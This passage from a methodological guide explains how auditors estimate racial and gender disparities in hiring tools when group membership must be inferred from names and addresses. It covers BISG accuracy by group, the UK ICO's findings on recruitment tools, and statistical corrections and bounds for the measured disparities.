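Perceived race is sometimes the right thing to measure, because people may discriminate based on what they see. Airbnb, for instance, had a research partner judge the apparent race of some users to find out whether hosts accepted them at different rates. Recruiters who look at profile photos could discriminate in the same way. But collecting photos just to audit a résumé screener that never receives them would create a new privacy risk for little benefit.

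Language models can predict race or gender from a full name without any census table. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) tested them on samples of 10,000 voters from Florida and North Carolina, where people state their race when they register, and they did better than BISG. They also did better in Alabama and South Carolina, which never post their voter lists publicly, so memorized lists do not explain the result. However, the comparison put BISG at a disadvantage. The samples had equal numbers of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters, whereas BISG assumes the real population mix, and the BISG estimates used the racial make-up of whole counties instead of neighbourhoods. The models' advantage could be smaller in an ordinary applicant pool.

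A model may also leave difficult names unlabelled. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) warns that accuracy figures are then misleading if they cover only the names a tool labelled. Suppose one tool labels 600 of 1,000 applicants and gets 570 right, while another labels all 1,000 and gets 850 right. The first is 95% accurate on the names it labelled and the second 85%, but the first correctly identified only 57% of all applicants. If the 400 it skipped are mostly from one group, the audit will underrepresent that group.

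Language models also tend not to account for how large each group is. When Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *ℓBISG*, asked one for typical Asian surnames, its list included Lee, although most Florida voters called Lee are white or Black. They therefore use such lists only as clues. Their method clusters similar names, checks whether each cluster is more common in the places where a racial group lives, and calculates probabilities from that pattern. It matched BISG's accuracy on US voters without using the census surname table.

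That result matters most outside the United States, because few other countries publish surnames by ethnic group. Chasalow and colleagues also applied the method to religious sects in Lebanon. The method works only where the groups' names barely overlap or local population figures are available for each group.

### How accurate the estimates are for each group

Most validation studies use voter files from Southern states that record self-reported race. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (Dasanaike, 2026) compares the most probable race according to BIFSG with self-reported race for more than 38 million voters in six states. Xin and colleagues made the same comparison for 1.85 million voters in North Carolina, and the table's percentages for that state come from their published counts.

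| Voters' stated race | Men labelled correctly, six states | Women labelled correctly, six states | Labelled correctly, North Carolina | Labelled white, North Carolina | Share of people given this label who belong to the group, North Carolina |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 91.9% | 90.6% | 91% | 91% | 86% |
| Black | 76.0% | 77.8% | 65% | 32% | 74% |
| Hispanic | 85.8% | 79.0% | 79% | 13% | 74% |
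| Asian | 64.8% | 55.2% | 57% | 21% | 67% |
| Others | – | – | 13% | 41% | 20% |

The last column is the "accuracy" that Xin and colleagues report. It is useful for judging a label, but it leaves out the people the method missed. In North Carolina, 74% of the voters BIFSG labelled Black were Black, but it identified only 65% of all Black voters. It labelled about 140,000 Black voters white and 82,000 white voters Black, so its count of Black voters was an eighth too low.

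Overall figures are even less informative. *STRATA* (2025) reports a 15.1% error rate for BISG on Florida voters, but that figure doesn't show how much BISG improves on labeling everyone white. In North Carolina, the labels were right for 81% of voters, but labeling everyone white would have been right for 67%.

The most favourable figures are concordance statistics, which *Trends in medical debt in the United States by imputed borrower race* cites as 0.93 to 0.95 for the four largest groups. A concordance of 0.93 for Black borrowers means that, 93% of the time, a randomly chosen Black borrower has a higher estimated probability of being Black than a randomly chosen borrower from another group. A method can rank people that well and still mislabel many of them, so an auditor should ask a vendor what share of each group the vendor's method labels correctly.

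The two studies' results for Black voters probably differ partly because their address data differed in precision. Dasanaike used the racial make-up of each block's registered voters, while Xin and colleagues used zip code areas. An employer whose application form asks only for a zip code can expect results closer to those in the North Carolina column.

### Where the errors fall

Black Americans often share surnames with white Americans, so the race estimate depends heavily on the address. A Black applicant with a common surname who lives in a mostly white area will usually be classified as white.

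**Women who take a husband's surname** get an estimate that reflects his background. Dasanaike looked at North Carolina women who had changed their surname and lived with a man of another race who shared the new one. BIFSG correctly labelled 13.5% of the Asian women and 10.9% of the Hispanic women using their new surnames, compared with 40.1% and 50.6% using their earlier ones. Across the six states, about 13% of Asian women shared the surname of a partner of another race. Excluding them cut the accuracy gap between Asian men and women from 9.6 to 4.9 percentage points, so these surnames account for about half of the gap.

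This error is a problem for an audit that combines race and sex, because the women it correctly identifies as Asian will be disproportionately unmarried or married to Asian men. Earlier surnames would help, but few application forms ask for them.

**Immigrants and their descendants** are more likely to have a surname that the census table omits. As Dasanaike and Imai explain, the table lists 156,620 surnames, each with at least 100 bearers, and covers about 90% of the population. In Florida and North Carolina, it lacked the surnames of 16% to 18% of Asian voters and 10% to 12% of Hispanic voters, compared with 6% to 11% of white voters. For an unlisted surname, BISG uses the place alone. If the applicant in the earlier example had an unlisted surname, their estimated probability of being Black would be 0.29 instead of 0.60.

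Dasanaike and Imai address this with a model that estimates race for an unlisted name from its resemblance to other names. Among North Carolina voters with unlisted surnames, the full-name version of the model reduced the average error in a neighbourhood's estimated Hispanic share from 12.2 to 3.0 percentage points. They trained this version on voters in four other Southern states and expect smaller gains outside the South. Voter files also omit noncitizen immigrants, many of whom apply for jobs.

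**Native American and multiracial people** are the hardest to identify. Few surnames or neighbourhoods distinguish them, and the results for the catch-all category in North Carolina show how badly the method does with small or mixed groups. *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research* cites a study in which datasets misclassified over 80% of people who called themselves American Indian or Alaska Native, though those datasets also assigned race in ways other than imputation. An auditor should not publish an impact ratio for these groups from BISG estimates.

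### Why applicants and employees are harder than voters

Dasanaike could pair each voter with the racial make-up of nearby voters. An employer doesn't have the equivalent figures for applicants, who are not a random sample of their neighbourhoods. In the worked example, the applicant's probability of being Black was 0.60. With the same name and address, the correct figure is 0.43 if Black residents of that neighbourhood are half as likely as other residents to apply for this job. It is 0.75 if Black residents are twice as likely to apply because the employer recruits through a historically Black university.

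Among voters with unlisted surnames, Dasanaike and Imai found that BISG's estimates for Black and Hispanic people were least accurate in the richest neighbourhoods, while its estimates for white people were least accurate in the poorest. A promotion audit that uses BISG is therefore likely to miss some of the Black managers who are most important to count, because well-paid employees can afford to live in mostly white suburbs.

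Many résumés give only a city or no address at all. Without an address, the estimate for the applicant in the example goes back to 0.30, the figure based on surname alone. Students may give a college address, which reflects the college's location more than their background.

Large résumé databases also include people outside the US, and US tables do not describe them. The auditor should restrict the estimates to US residents, but this requires a country field, which was often blank in the pymetrics data.

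The best safeguard is to test BISG on the employer's own records. If some applicants stated their race, the auditor can compare their answers with the BISG estimates and publish the results for each racial group, separately for men and women and for selected and rejected applicants. Meta, which used BISG to study its US users, paid a panel of them to state their race for such a check. People who answer may differ from those who do not, so a good result supports the estimates but does not prove they are accurate for all applicants.

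### The UK regulator's findings on recruitment tools

Between August 2023 and May 2024, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) audited developers of AI recruitment tools with their consent. The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) describes several tools that estimated gender and ethnicity, often from a name alone, instead of asking candidates. Some used the estimates to monitor bias, and one let recruiters use them to filter candidates of a particular gender or ethnicity in or out of search results.

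The ICO objected that vendors often had no lawful basis for inferring these characteristics and had not recognised that inferred ethnicity is special category data. Candidates often did not know that the vendors were doing it. The ICO also judged the estimates "not accurate enough to monitor bias effectively", since they worked only for broad categories such as white, Black and Asian, and vendors generally could not show that they were reliable. It told vendors to collect accurate information lawfully, for example through an optional survey. One of the vendors it audited, Sapia.ai, writes in *ICO Recommendations for AI Tools in Recruitment* that it stopped inferring such data from names in late 2023.

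The ICO went further in its key recommendations, stating that inferred data will not be accurate enough and so will not comply with the law. Its evidence doesn't fully support this, because the audits found vendors who had no proof of accuracy but did not test every possible method. Even so, a UK employer would be unwise to rely on inferred data against the regulator's advice, especially without a British equivalent of the census surname table.

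Employers seem to have moved towards asking candidates for their demographic data. On 31 March 2026, the ICO published a report, *Recruitment rewired*, and draft guidance on automated recruitment decisions, according to DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026). The report draws on voluntary discussions with over 30 employers. Its chapter *Fairness, bias and discrimination* found that most of these employers' tools ended with an optional question about demographics, and that employers used the answers to monitor bias, not to choose candidates. The chapter does not revisit inference from names. Consultation on the draft guidance was due to close on 29 May, according to Browne Jacobson's *Algorithms in the hiring room*.

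### Whether to infer identity at all

Wrong guesses misdescribe people, but Bogen points out that correct guesses can also harm them. A correct guess can reveal something a person chose to keep private, and exposing a characteristic such as gender identity can put that person in danger. She advises particular caution when inferring characteristics that others can't observe, and worries that even careful work may encourage less scrupulous people to imitate it.

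Consent is a separate problem. Someone who ticked "prefer not to say" has refused to give the information, and running their surname through BISG overrides that refusal.

Defenders of inference reply that an audit needs group totals, not individual labels. If ten applicants each have a 0.60 probability of being Black, the auditor can add six to the estimated number of Black applicants without deciding which six. This is also more accurate than labelling all ten Black. Chasalow and colleagues estimated the racial make-up of Florida's voters both ways. Giving each voter their most probable race overstated the white share by 5.8 percentage points and understated the Black share by 2.2. Averaging the probabilities understated the white share by 1.4 points and the Black share by 0.8. Labelling individuals also tends to shrink the measured disparity between groups.

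The software can add each probability to the total and then immediately discard it. Meta designed its system to keep no lasting prediction for any individual and to release only aggregate results, although it briefly labelled users whose probability exceeded 50%. Encryption can hide even the intermediate values from the people running the audit. Bogen finds a similar distinction in healthcare, where organisations commonly estimate race for populations but discourage estimating it for individual patients.

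This defence is convincing on misuse, because there is no gender or race field to filter candidates by. It is weaker on accuracy, since adding up probabilities does not correct for married names or for applicants who differ from their neighbours. It also does little for small groups, such as a promotion round with ten candidates, where the total is either too uncertain to use or so certain that it reveals individual candidates' gender or race. And it does not answer the objection about consent. An auditor can respect explicit refusals by leaving those people out of the estimates and calculating bounds for them instead, though this widens the range of possible results.

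Bogen also describes comparing selection rates across places, which avoids inferring anyone's race. An auditor might find, for example, that a screener rejects a higher share of applicants from majority-Black zip codes than from majority-white ones. Such a finding can justify a closer look at the tool, but it cannot show whether Black applicants fare worse than white applicants from the same zip code.

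## Estimating a disparity when group membership is uncertain or held elsewhere

An auditor who has inferred each candidate's group still has to turn those guesses into selection rates. The simplest method treats every guess as correct, but this usually gives the wrong disparity and can make a failing tool appear to pass. Better methods each require an extra assumption or extra data.

### How labelling errors hide a disparity

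Suppose a tool assesses 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B. It selects 480 from A and 360 from B, so the selection rates are 0.48 and 0.36 and the impact ratio is 0.75. The auditor must rely on inferred group labels, which are wrong for a random 20% of each group.

The people labelled A are then 800 members of A and 200 members of B, and their selection rate is a mixture of the two true rates:

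$$0.8 \times 0.48 + 0.2 \times 0.36 = 0.456$$

For the people labelled B, the same calculation gives 0.8 × 0.36 + 0.2 × 0.48 = 0.384. The audit's ratio is 0.384 / 0.456 = 0.84, so a tool that fails the four-fifths rule appears to pass.

The gap between the rates has shrunk from 0.12 to 0.072, which is 0.6 of its true size. If the labelling errors have nothing to do with the tool's decisions, the shrinkage follows a simple rule:

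$$\text{observed gap} = \text{true gap} \times (1 - e_A - e_B)$$

Here $e_A$ is the share of people labelled A who belong to B, and $e_B$ is the share of people labelled B who belong to A. In the example, 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6, so dividing 0.072 by 0.6 recovers the true gap of 0.12. *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2022) derives this relationship. It implies that bad labels cause the largest errors when the true disparity is large, which is when the audit matters most.

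The auditor cannot divide the ratio by 0.6 in the same way, but can calculate it from the gap. The groups are equally large and the tool selected 42% of everyone, so a gap of 0.12 means selection rates of 0.48 and 0.36 and a ratio of 0.75.

An auditor can easily use the wrong error rates in this formula. Suppose a vendor reports that its labels are right for 90% of each group, and that A has 900 members and B has 100. The labels correctly identify 90 members of B, but they also put 90 members of A in B, so half of the people labelled B are wrongly labelled. The correct factor is 0.49, not the 0.8 calculated from the vendor's figure. With the same true selection rates as before, the audit would show a ratio of 0.88, and dividing the observed gap by 0.8 would give 0.07 instead of the true 0.12.

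The correction does not make weak evidence stronger either. Dividing the gap by 0.6 also divides its standard error by 0.6, so if chance could explain the gap before the correction, it still can afterwards.

The correction fails badly when the errors are related to the tool's decisions. Suppose the labels are again wrong for 200 people in each group, but the mislabelled members of B are mostly well-paid people who live among members of A, and the tool selected 120 of them. The mislabelled members of A mostly live in poorer areas, and the tool selected 60 of them. The selection rate is now 0.54 for people labelled A and 0.30 for people labelled B. The observed gap of 0.24 is already twice the true one, and dividing by 0.6 raises it to 0.40.

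### Labelling people or weighting them

When a person's group label depends on their address, errors in the label are normally related to the decisions being audited, because addresses also reflect income and schooling. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) worked out in *Fairness Under Unawareness* how this affects two common estimates. Both start from each person's probability of belonging to a group, calculated by BISG or a similar method.

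One method labels people. It assigns a person to a group if the probability exceeds a threshold, such as 0.5 or 0.8, and leaves out anyone who doesn't reach the threshold for any group. The other method weights people, so that someone with a 0.7 probability of belonging to A counts as 0.7 of a person in A and 0.3 of a person in B. The weighted selection rate of a group is

$$\frac{\sum_i p_i\, y_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

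where $p_i$ is the probability that person $i$ belongs to the group, and $y_i$ is 1 if the tool selected that person and 0 if not.

Each example in the table has two areas of equal size. Group A makes up 70% of the richer area and 30% of the poorer one, and the auditor knows only where people live. The first two rows are loan-approval examples from Chen and colleagues, and the other two vary the approval rates.

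| Approved in richer area | Approved in poorer area | True gap | Gap after labelling | Gap after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 100%, B 100% | A 0%, B 0% | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| A 70%, B 80% | A 20%, B 30% | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| A 80%, B 60% | A 40%, B 20% | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| A 48%, B 36% | A 48%, B 36% | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Weighting goes wrong only because it assigns both groups the average rate of their area, which misses any difference between the groups within an area. It understates the disparity when members of A do better than members of B from the same area, as in the last two rows, and overstates it when members of B do better, as in the second row. It is exactly right in the first row, where the decision depends on the area alone.

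Labelling has two sources of error, which can have opposite effects on the measured gap. Differences between areas inflate it. In the first row, the method labels everyone in the richer area as A, including the 30% who belong to B. These residents are the only members of B with approved loans, so B's measured rate falls to zero. Differences between neighbours can add to this error or offset it. In the last row, the areas don't differ, and labelling shrinks the gap just as random errors do.

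Chen and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, which include the applicants' stated race. They estimated race from the racial make-up of each applicant's census tract, without using names. Labelling overstated the gaps in approval rates between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, which helps explain why critics of the Ally Bank settlement found that BISG exaggerated disparities. Weighting understated the same gaps, because most people lived in tracts where white applicants had higher approval rates than their Black or Hispanic neighbours. For Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, labelling could err in either direction, and weighting gave estimates that were only slightly too low.

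The size of the labelling error also depended on the threshold. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the share of applicants left out from 6.5% to 63% and made the overstatement worse. The error was smaller at 0.5 only because two sources of error partly cancelled out, so this result does not show that 0.5 is a good choice in general. Because the threshold affects the estimated disparity, an auditor who sets it after seeing the results can influence the estimate.

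Weighting isn't always closer to the truth, but it is the better default because the auditor has to judge only whether members of A do better than members of B with similar names and addresses. In most audits that prompt concern, they probably do. The true ratio is then probably lower than the weighted one, so a weighted ratio below 0.8 is a serious warning, and even a weighted ratio of 0.9 offers little reassurance. This assumes that the probabilities of group membership are right for the people in the audit, and they may not be if applicants differ from their neighbours.

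Weighting would have no bias if the auditor estimated group probabilities from exactly the inputs the screening model uses, because the model's decisions depend only on those inputs. But BISG uses names and addresses, while a screening model may use education and work history. To estimate race from education and work history, the auditor would need a dataset that records all three for similar people.

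### What a small labelled sample adds

A labelled sample is a set of people whose true group the auditor knows, usually because they stated it. Even a small sample can show whether the estimates are too high or too low. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (Elzayn, Black and colleagues, 2023) uses such a sample to check whether the true disparity lies between two estimates that the auditor can compute for everyone.

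One of these is the weighted gap. The other comes from fitting a straight line that relates selection to the probability of belonging to a group, and taking the difference between the line's values at probabilities of 1 and 0. Suppose two equally large areas are 90% A and 90% B. The tool selects 50% of A and 40% of B in the first area, and 46% of A and 36% of B in the second. The true gap is 13.2 percentage points, but the auditor sees only overall selection rates of 49% in the first area and 37% in the second.

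Weighting gives a gap of 0.096. On the line, the selection rate rises by 0.12 as the probability of belonging to A rises from 0.1 to 0.9. Extending the line to cover probabilities from 0 to 1 gives a gap of 0.12 / 0.8 = 0.15. The true gap lies between these two estimates, and the true impact ratio of 0.73 lies between the estimated ratios of 0.70 and 0.80.

Elzayn and colleagues prove when this works. Let $Y$ be 1 for people the tool selected, $G$ be 1 for members of A, and $p$ be the estimated probability of belonging to A. In a large sample, with $D$ as the true gap, the two estimates are

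$$D_{\text{weighted}} = D - \frac{E[\mathrm{Cov}(Y, G \mid p)]}{\mathrm{Var}(G)} \qquad D_{\text{line}} = D + \frac{E[\mathrm{Cov}(Y, p \mid G)]}{\mathrm{Var}(p)}$$

The variances are always positive, so the covariances decide the direction of each error. Weighting gives too low a figure and the line gives too high a figure when both of these conditions hold on average:

- Among people with the same estimated probability, the tool selects members of A more often than members of B.
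- Among people who really belong to the same group, the tool selects those with a higher estimated probability of belonging to A more often.

If both conditions are reversed, the two estimates swap places and the true gap still lies between them. If only one is reversed, it may not. In the second row of the earlier table, members of B do better than their neighbours, but the richer area does better overall. The true gap there is 0.10, but weighting gives 0.18 and the line gives 1.15, which is impossible because a gap between two rates cannot exceed 1.

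Both conditions are plausible for a résumé screener that rewards unbroken employment, because unbroken employment may be more common in group A and in the areas where its members live. But the first condition could fail if an employer recruits heavily from a historically Black university. The auditor needs the labelled sample to check whether the conditions hold.

Elzayn and colleagues tested the method on voter records from six Southern states that record self-reported race. They trained models to predict who voted in 2016 and measured how the predictions differed between Black and other voters. In each state they used 150,000 people but revealed the race of only 1,500, or 1%, to check the conditions. Allowing for sampling error, the range contained the true disparity in every test and nearly always showed its direction. On average, it was 3.8 times narrower than a range that does not use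 labelled people.

Those 1,500 people were chosen at random. If the sample consists of volunteers instead, the range can pass the check when it should fail. A government agency may be able to match its records to a file that contains race, but an employer will usually need to survey a random sample afterward.

An auditor can also use the same kind of sample to correct the estimate directly, even when the labelling errors are related to the tool's decisions. In the earlier example, where the audit showed a gap of 0.24 instead of 0.12, the auditor could draw a random sample from each of these four sets of people and ask them which group they belong to.

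| Inferred label and decision | People | Share who say they belong to B | Estimated members of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, selected | 540 | 22.2% | 120 |
| A, rejected | 460 | 17.4% | 80 |
| B, selected | 300 | 80% | 240 |
| B, rejected | 700 | 80% | 560 |

An estimated 360 people in B were selected (120 + 240), out of an estimated 1,000 members, so B's selection rate is 0.36. The remaining 480 selected people and 520 rejected people belong to A, whose rate is 0.48. The correction works because the auditor measured the errors separately for selected and rejected people. The auditor could not make this correction with an overall accuracy figure or one borrowed from voter files.

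With 200 replies from each row, the auditor would know the gap among these 2,000 candidates to within about four and a half percentage points. Asking 800 people at random and ignoring the inferred labels would give a margin of about five points. Labels that are wrong for one person in five therefore add little once the auditor has a good sample. They help more when they are more accurate or when the sample is a tiny fraction of the pool.

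### Regression audits that use inferred race

Many audits compare groups after adjusting for other differences. A pay audit, for example, may fit a regression that predicts salary from job grade, experience and race, and treat the coefficient for a racial group as the unexplained gap. The March 2026 study by Xin and colleagues tests how that coefficient changes when the auditor uses inferred race.

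The researchers matched each North Carolina voter from their accuracy test to a car insurance price from a comparison website, using the voter's zip code, age group and gender. The prices were monthly averages for a standard driver with a clean record and the same model of car, and varied only by those three characteristics. They then ran the regression once with stated race and once with the most likely race according to BIFSG, the version of BISG that adds first names.

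To isolate the effect of mixing the groups, they also replaced each voter's price with the average for that voter's stated race, then compared the groups using the inferred labels. Any remaining distortion could come only from people being in the wrong group. The table shows how many more dollars per month each group would pay than white voters, with no other factors in the regression.

| Group | Stated race | Mixing alone | Inferred race |
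|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |
| Other | 2.53 | 1.33 | 2.93 |

Mislabelling mixes the groups, which shrinks the measured gaps between them. White voters labelled Black lowered the measured Black average, and Black voters labelled white raised the white one. On its own, this would have cut the Black–white gap by about a third.

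With real prices, however, inferred race overstated the gap by 29%. The errors were related to the prices because both depend on zip code. When BIFSG mislabels Black voters as white in mostly white areas with cheap insurance, more expensive areas become over-represented among the people it labels Black. An auditor who scaled the result up to compensate for the mixing of groups would have reported a gap of about $5.30, twice the true figure.

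Even after the researchers controlled for age, gender and each zip code's income, poverty and unemployment, the Black–white gap was $1.74 with stated race and $2.27 with inferred race. The Asian and Hispanic gaps were almost the same with either measure. Inferred labels can therefore be adequate for one group and misleading for another in the same regression.

Insurance prices depend on addresses more directly than most employment decisions do, so the overstatement may be smaller for a résumé screener that doesn't use location. It could be just as large for salaries, which differ between cities, or for a tool that scores commuting distance.

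Xin and colleagues also describe a correction called BIRDiE, which uses surnames to separate the effect of race from that of place. It assumes that a surname has no influence on the outcome once race, location and other recorded factors are known. This assumption is reasonable for a model that never receives names, but poor when a recruiter or a language model reads the whole résumé, because a reaction to the name may be the discrimination the audit is meant to detect.

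### Using several weak proxies

Zhu and colleagues argue that an auditor can correct the errors without knowing anyone's true group, and that inaccurate proxies are preferable because they reveal less about individuals. The method needs three proxies that are each better than guessing. If the proxies make their mistakes independently, the auditor can estimate how accurate each one is from the pattern of agreement between them.

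A simple case shows why. Suppose two groups are equally large and each proxy is equally accurate for both. The first and second proxies agree on 62% of people, the first and third on 59%, and the second and third on 56%. Pure guessing would produce 50% agreement. For any pair, doubling the agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives the product of two numbers, one for each proxy, where each number is twice the proxy's accuracy minus 1. The three products are 0.24, 0.18 and 0.12. The first proxy's number is therefore

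$$\sqrt{\frac{0.24 \times 0.18}{0.12}} = 0.6$$

which means that it is 80% accurate. The same calculation gives 70% and 65% for the others. With two proxies there would be one equation and two unknowns, which is why the method needs three. The full version also handles groups of different sizes and error rates that differ between them.

The researchers tested the method on COMPAS, a dataset of US criminal defendants, using three free programs that infer race from names with an average accuracy of 69%. The audited models predicted reoffending, and the true disparity was about 0.2. Estimates made directly from the inferred labels were 41% to 51% too low. After the correction, the error was 11% to 31%. Weighting people by their probability of belonging to each racial group did worse than giving each person a single label, with an error of 58% to 67%.

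The correction is an improvement, but it depends heavily on the proxies making independent mistakes. Three programs that all use names will tend to misclassify the same people, such as a Black defendant with a surname that is common among white Americans. They therefore agree too often, appear more accurate than they are, and lead to too small a correction. Three copies of one program would always agree and appear perfect. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the proxies' mistakes may not have been independent in the COMPAS test. They recommend training proxies on different sources of data and checking independence with a statistical test on the proxies' guesses. The test is weak protection, because any two useful proxies track the same true group, so their guesses are correlated even when their mistakes are independent.

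The method did best in a second test, on photographs of celebrities, where the researchers added random errors to an accurate gender classifier. When its accuracy had fallen to 58%, the uncorrected disparity estimate was off by 78%, while the two versions of the correction were off by 9% and 20%. But at 82% accuracy, one version was off by 21%, compared with 7% without correction. The researchers advise correcting when the proxy is wrong for at least 15% of people or the disparity is at least 0.1.

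If an auditor randomly flips 40% of the labels, nobody can learn much from one person's label, and the group totals still contain some information, so the privacy argument is sound. The flips are also unrelated to the tool's decisions, so the simple formula given at the start applies. But the factor is then 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the correction makes the margin of error five times as large, and the auditor needs a very large pool.

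Employers will find it hard to get three independent proxies. Names and addresses are two, but even those are related within a group, as they are among Asian Americans. Self-reported gender or race from a few hundred people is usually easier to obtain and defend.

### When decisions and demographics are in separate datasets

Sometimes the auditor has no labelled sample and no estimate they trust of each person's probability of belonging to a group. They have one dataset with the tool's decisions and some detail about each candidate, such as a postcode. Another dataset gives the demographic make-up of each postcode, but no identifier links the two. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, show how to calculate every disparity consistent with both datasets.

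Suppose a postcode has 100 candidates, 90 from group B and 10 from group A, and the tool selected 50 of them. If all 50 belong to B, B's selection rate is 50 / 90 = 0.56. If the 50 include all 10 members of A, only 40 belong to B, and B's rate is 40 / 90 = 0.44. B's rate must therefore lie between 0.44 and 0.56, but A's rate could be anything from 0 to 1.

If B makes up half of the postcode instead, the 50 selected people could be exactly the 50 members of B or exactly the 50 members of A. B's rate could then be anything from 0 to 1 as well. In general, if $g$ is the share of candidates in the postcode who belong to B and $s$ is the share whom the tool selected, B's rate lies in this range:

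$$\frac{\max(0,\; s + g - 1)}{g} \;\le\; \text{B's selection rate} \;\le\; \frac{\min(s,\; g)}{g}$$

The auditor finds the overall range by adding up the lowest possible counts across postcodes, then the highest. Suppose a postcode next to the 90% B one has 100 candidates, 10 of them in B, and the tool selected 60 of the 100. Across both postcodes, each group has 100 members. The tool selected between 40 and 60 members of B, and the rest of the 110 selected people belong to A, so the impact ratio for B could be as low as 40 / 70 = 0.57 or as high as 60 / 50 = 1.20. Weighting would give a ratio of 0.86, but the auditor has no basis in the data for preferring that figure without assuming that people in the same postcode have the same chance of selection whatever their group.

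More candidates from the same postcodes would not narrow this range, because it comes from the missing link between the datasets. The range narrows only if the details the datasets share predict either the group or the decision very well. If they predict one of them perfectly, the range shrinks to a single figure.

When the selection rate is low, an auditor can sometimes rule out a large difference between the groups' rates and still be unable to apply the four-fifths rule, which depends on their ratio. If the tool selects 2% of the candidates in a postcode where half the candidates belong to group B, each group's rate must be between 0% and 4%. The gap between the groups is then at most four percentage points, but the ratio could be anything.

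Kallus and colleagues tried the method on 14,903 mortgage applications, using county, income or both as the shared details. Every range contained the true gap in approval rates, but all were too wide to rule out equal rates. Adding income to county barely narrowed the range. When they assumed that approval rates change only gradually with income, the range based on income narrowed enough to suggest that white applicants' approval rate was higher than Black applicants' or about the same.

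A medical example gave much clearer results. For 4,891 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner, the shared details were genetic variants closely related to both race and the right dose. Among patients who needed a high dose, the ranges showed that a dosing formula was less likely to identify Asian patients than others. Personnel records rarely contain anything that predicts race as well as those genes do, so ranges for a hiring tool will usually resemble the mortgage results.

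Kallus and colleagues conclude that any single estimate from proxies alone is in some sense spurious. That is true when an auditor has only two unlinked datasets, but it doesn't rule out a single estimate when the auditor has further evidence. Elzayn and colleagues knew the race of 1% of the people in their voter data, and this gave them much narrower ranges than the unlinked method, whose ranges were too wide to show even which group was worse off.

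### Combining an employer's data with public tables

The shared detail can be something other than a postcode, such as occupation. A census table may give occupation by ethnicity, and an employer or vendor may hold occupation along with the other inputs to its model. Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues tested how much an auditor can learn from two such sources in *Beyond Internal Data* (August 2025). They compared single estimates with ranges that cover every possible way of joining the two sources.

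To test the ranges, they simulated 25,000 audits with one model input, one shared detail and one protected attribute, all binary. For each audit, they calculated the impact ratio in thousands of possible populations. The range contained the true ratio every time, even when the two sources disagreed about the shared detail. But it was 1.83 wide on average, enough to stretch from 0.4 to above 2.

The researchers also averaged the possible ratios in each audit and compared the result with the true ratio. The errors averaged only −0.01 across all the audits, but their standard deviation was 0.41, so large errors in both directions had cancelled out. The researchers' description of the estimate as reasonably accurate is therefore too generous. An auditor assessing one tool cannot tell whether the tool passes the four-fifths rule from an estimate of 0.9 that could easily be off by 0.4.

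One of the tests on real data was more encouraging. It used Adult, a US dataset on the incomes of 45,222 people. The researchers put capital gains and marital status in one file, and marital status and sex in another. Every ratio consistent with the two files was below 0.8, so an auditor could have established the disparity without seeing anyone's sex next to the model's prediction. This probably worked because marital status was in both files and was also an input to the model.

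The single estimates depend on an assumption about how the sources are related. The researchers tried two. The simpler one is that, among people whose shared details match, the protected attribute is unrelated to the model's other inputs. The other is that people fall into a few hidden types, and that within each type all the characteristics are unrelated to one another. The table shows how far each estimate was from the true impact ratio.

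| Dataset | People | Attribute | Error with the simpler assumption | Error with hidden types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 45,222 | Sex | 0.047 | 0.162 |
| COMPAS | 5,278 | Race | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| German Credit | 1,000 | Sex | 0.178 | 0.190 |

An error of 0.18 can turn a true ratio of 0.72 into a reported 0.90. The auditor could not have determined from the two separate sources that the assumption was safe for COMPAS but unsafe for German Credit, a dataset of loan applicants.

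The method for calculating ranges is also hard to scale. With two model inputs, one shared detail and two protected attributes, checking 100 values for each unknown would mean testing 10³⁶ combinations. Kallus and colleagues give formulas that avoid this search for a simple comparison of two groups. A census table describes residents rather than applicants, so even a range that allows for every possible link between the sources can miss the true ratio.

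### Choosing between a single estimate, a correction and a range

The choice depends mainly on whether the auditor knows the true group of any people whose decisions they can also see.

If auditors have a random sample of people whose gender or race is known, covering both selected and rejected candidates, they should report a corrected estimate with its margin of error. A sample too small for a useful correction may still be large enough to check the conditions set out by Elzayn and colleagues. If those conditions hold, auditors can report the weighted and straight-line estimates as the two ends of a range. A sample of volunteers is suitable for either step only if there is good reason to think that they resemble the people who didn't answer.

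Without such a sample, the auditor should report the full range of disparities consistent with the data. They can add a weighted estimate as an illustration if they state the assumption behind it and whether it is likely to overstate or understate the disparity.

An uncorrected estimate is enough on its own only if the decision depends solely on the information used to estimate group membership, which makes weighting accurate, or if the labels are so good that even the worst pattern of errors would not change the conclusion. To test the second condition, the auditor can reassign the largest plausible number of mislabelled people between groups in the way that most weakens the conclusion. For example, if the labels are wrong for at most 10 of 1,000 people in each group, and the tool selected 480 people from one group and 300 from the other, no pattern of errors could raise the ratio of selection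 rates from 0.63 to 0.8.

If the range includes both 0.8 and 1, as it does for the two postcodes, the auditor cannot say whether the tool has a disparate impact. A more complex model of the same data will only replace the missing information with assumptions. The auditor's time is better spent getting a few hundred candidates to state their group.

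## Using synthetic records and constructed applicants

An auditor who lacks real data can create synthetic records or constructed applicants. The two are easy to confuse, but they test different things, and a tool can pass one test and fail the other. Synthetic records describe artificial people whose characteristics follow the statistics of a real population. The auditor uses them to estimate how often a tool would select men and women from that population. Constructed applicants are applications that are identical except for a signal of gender or race, such as a name. The auditor uses them to find out whether that signal changes the tool's output.

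### Building synthetic records from two files

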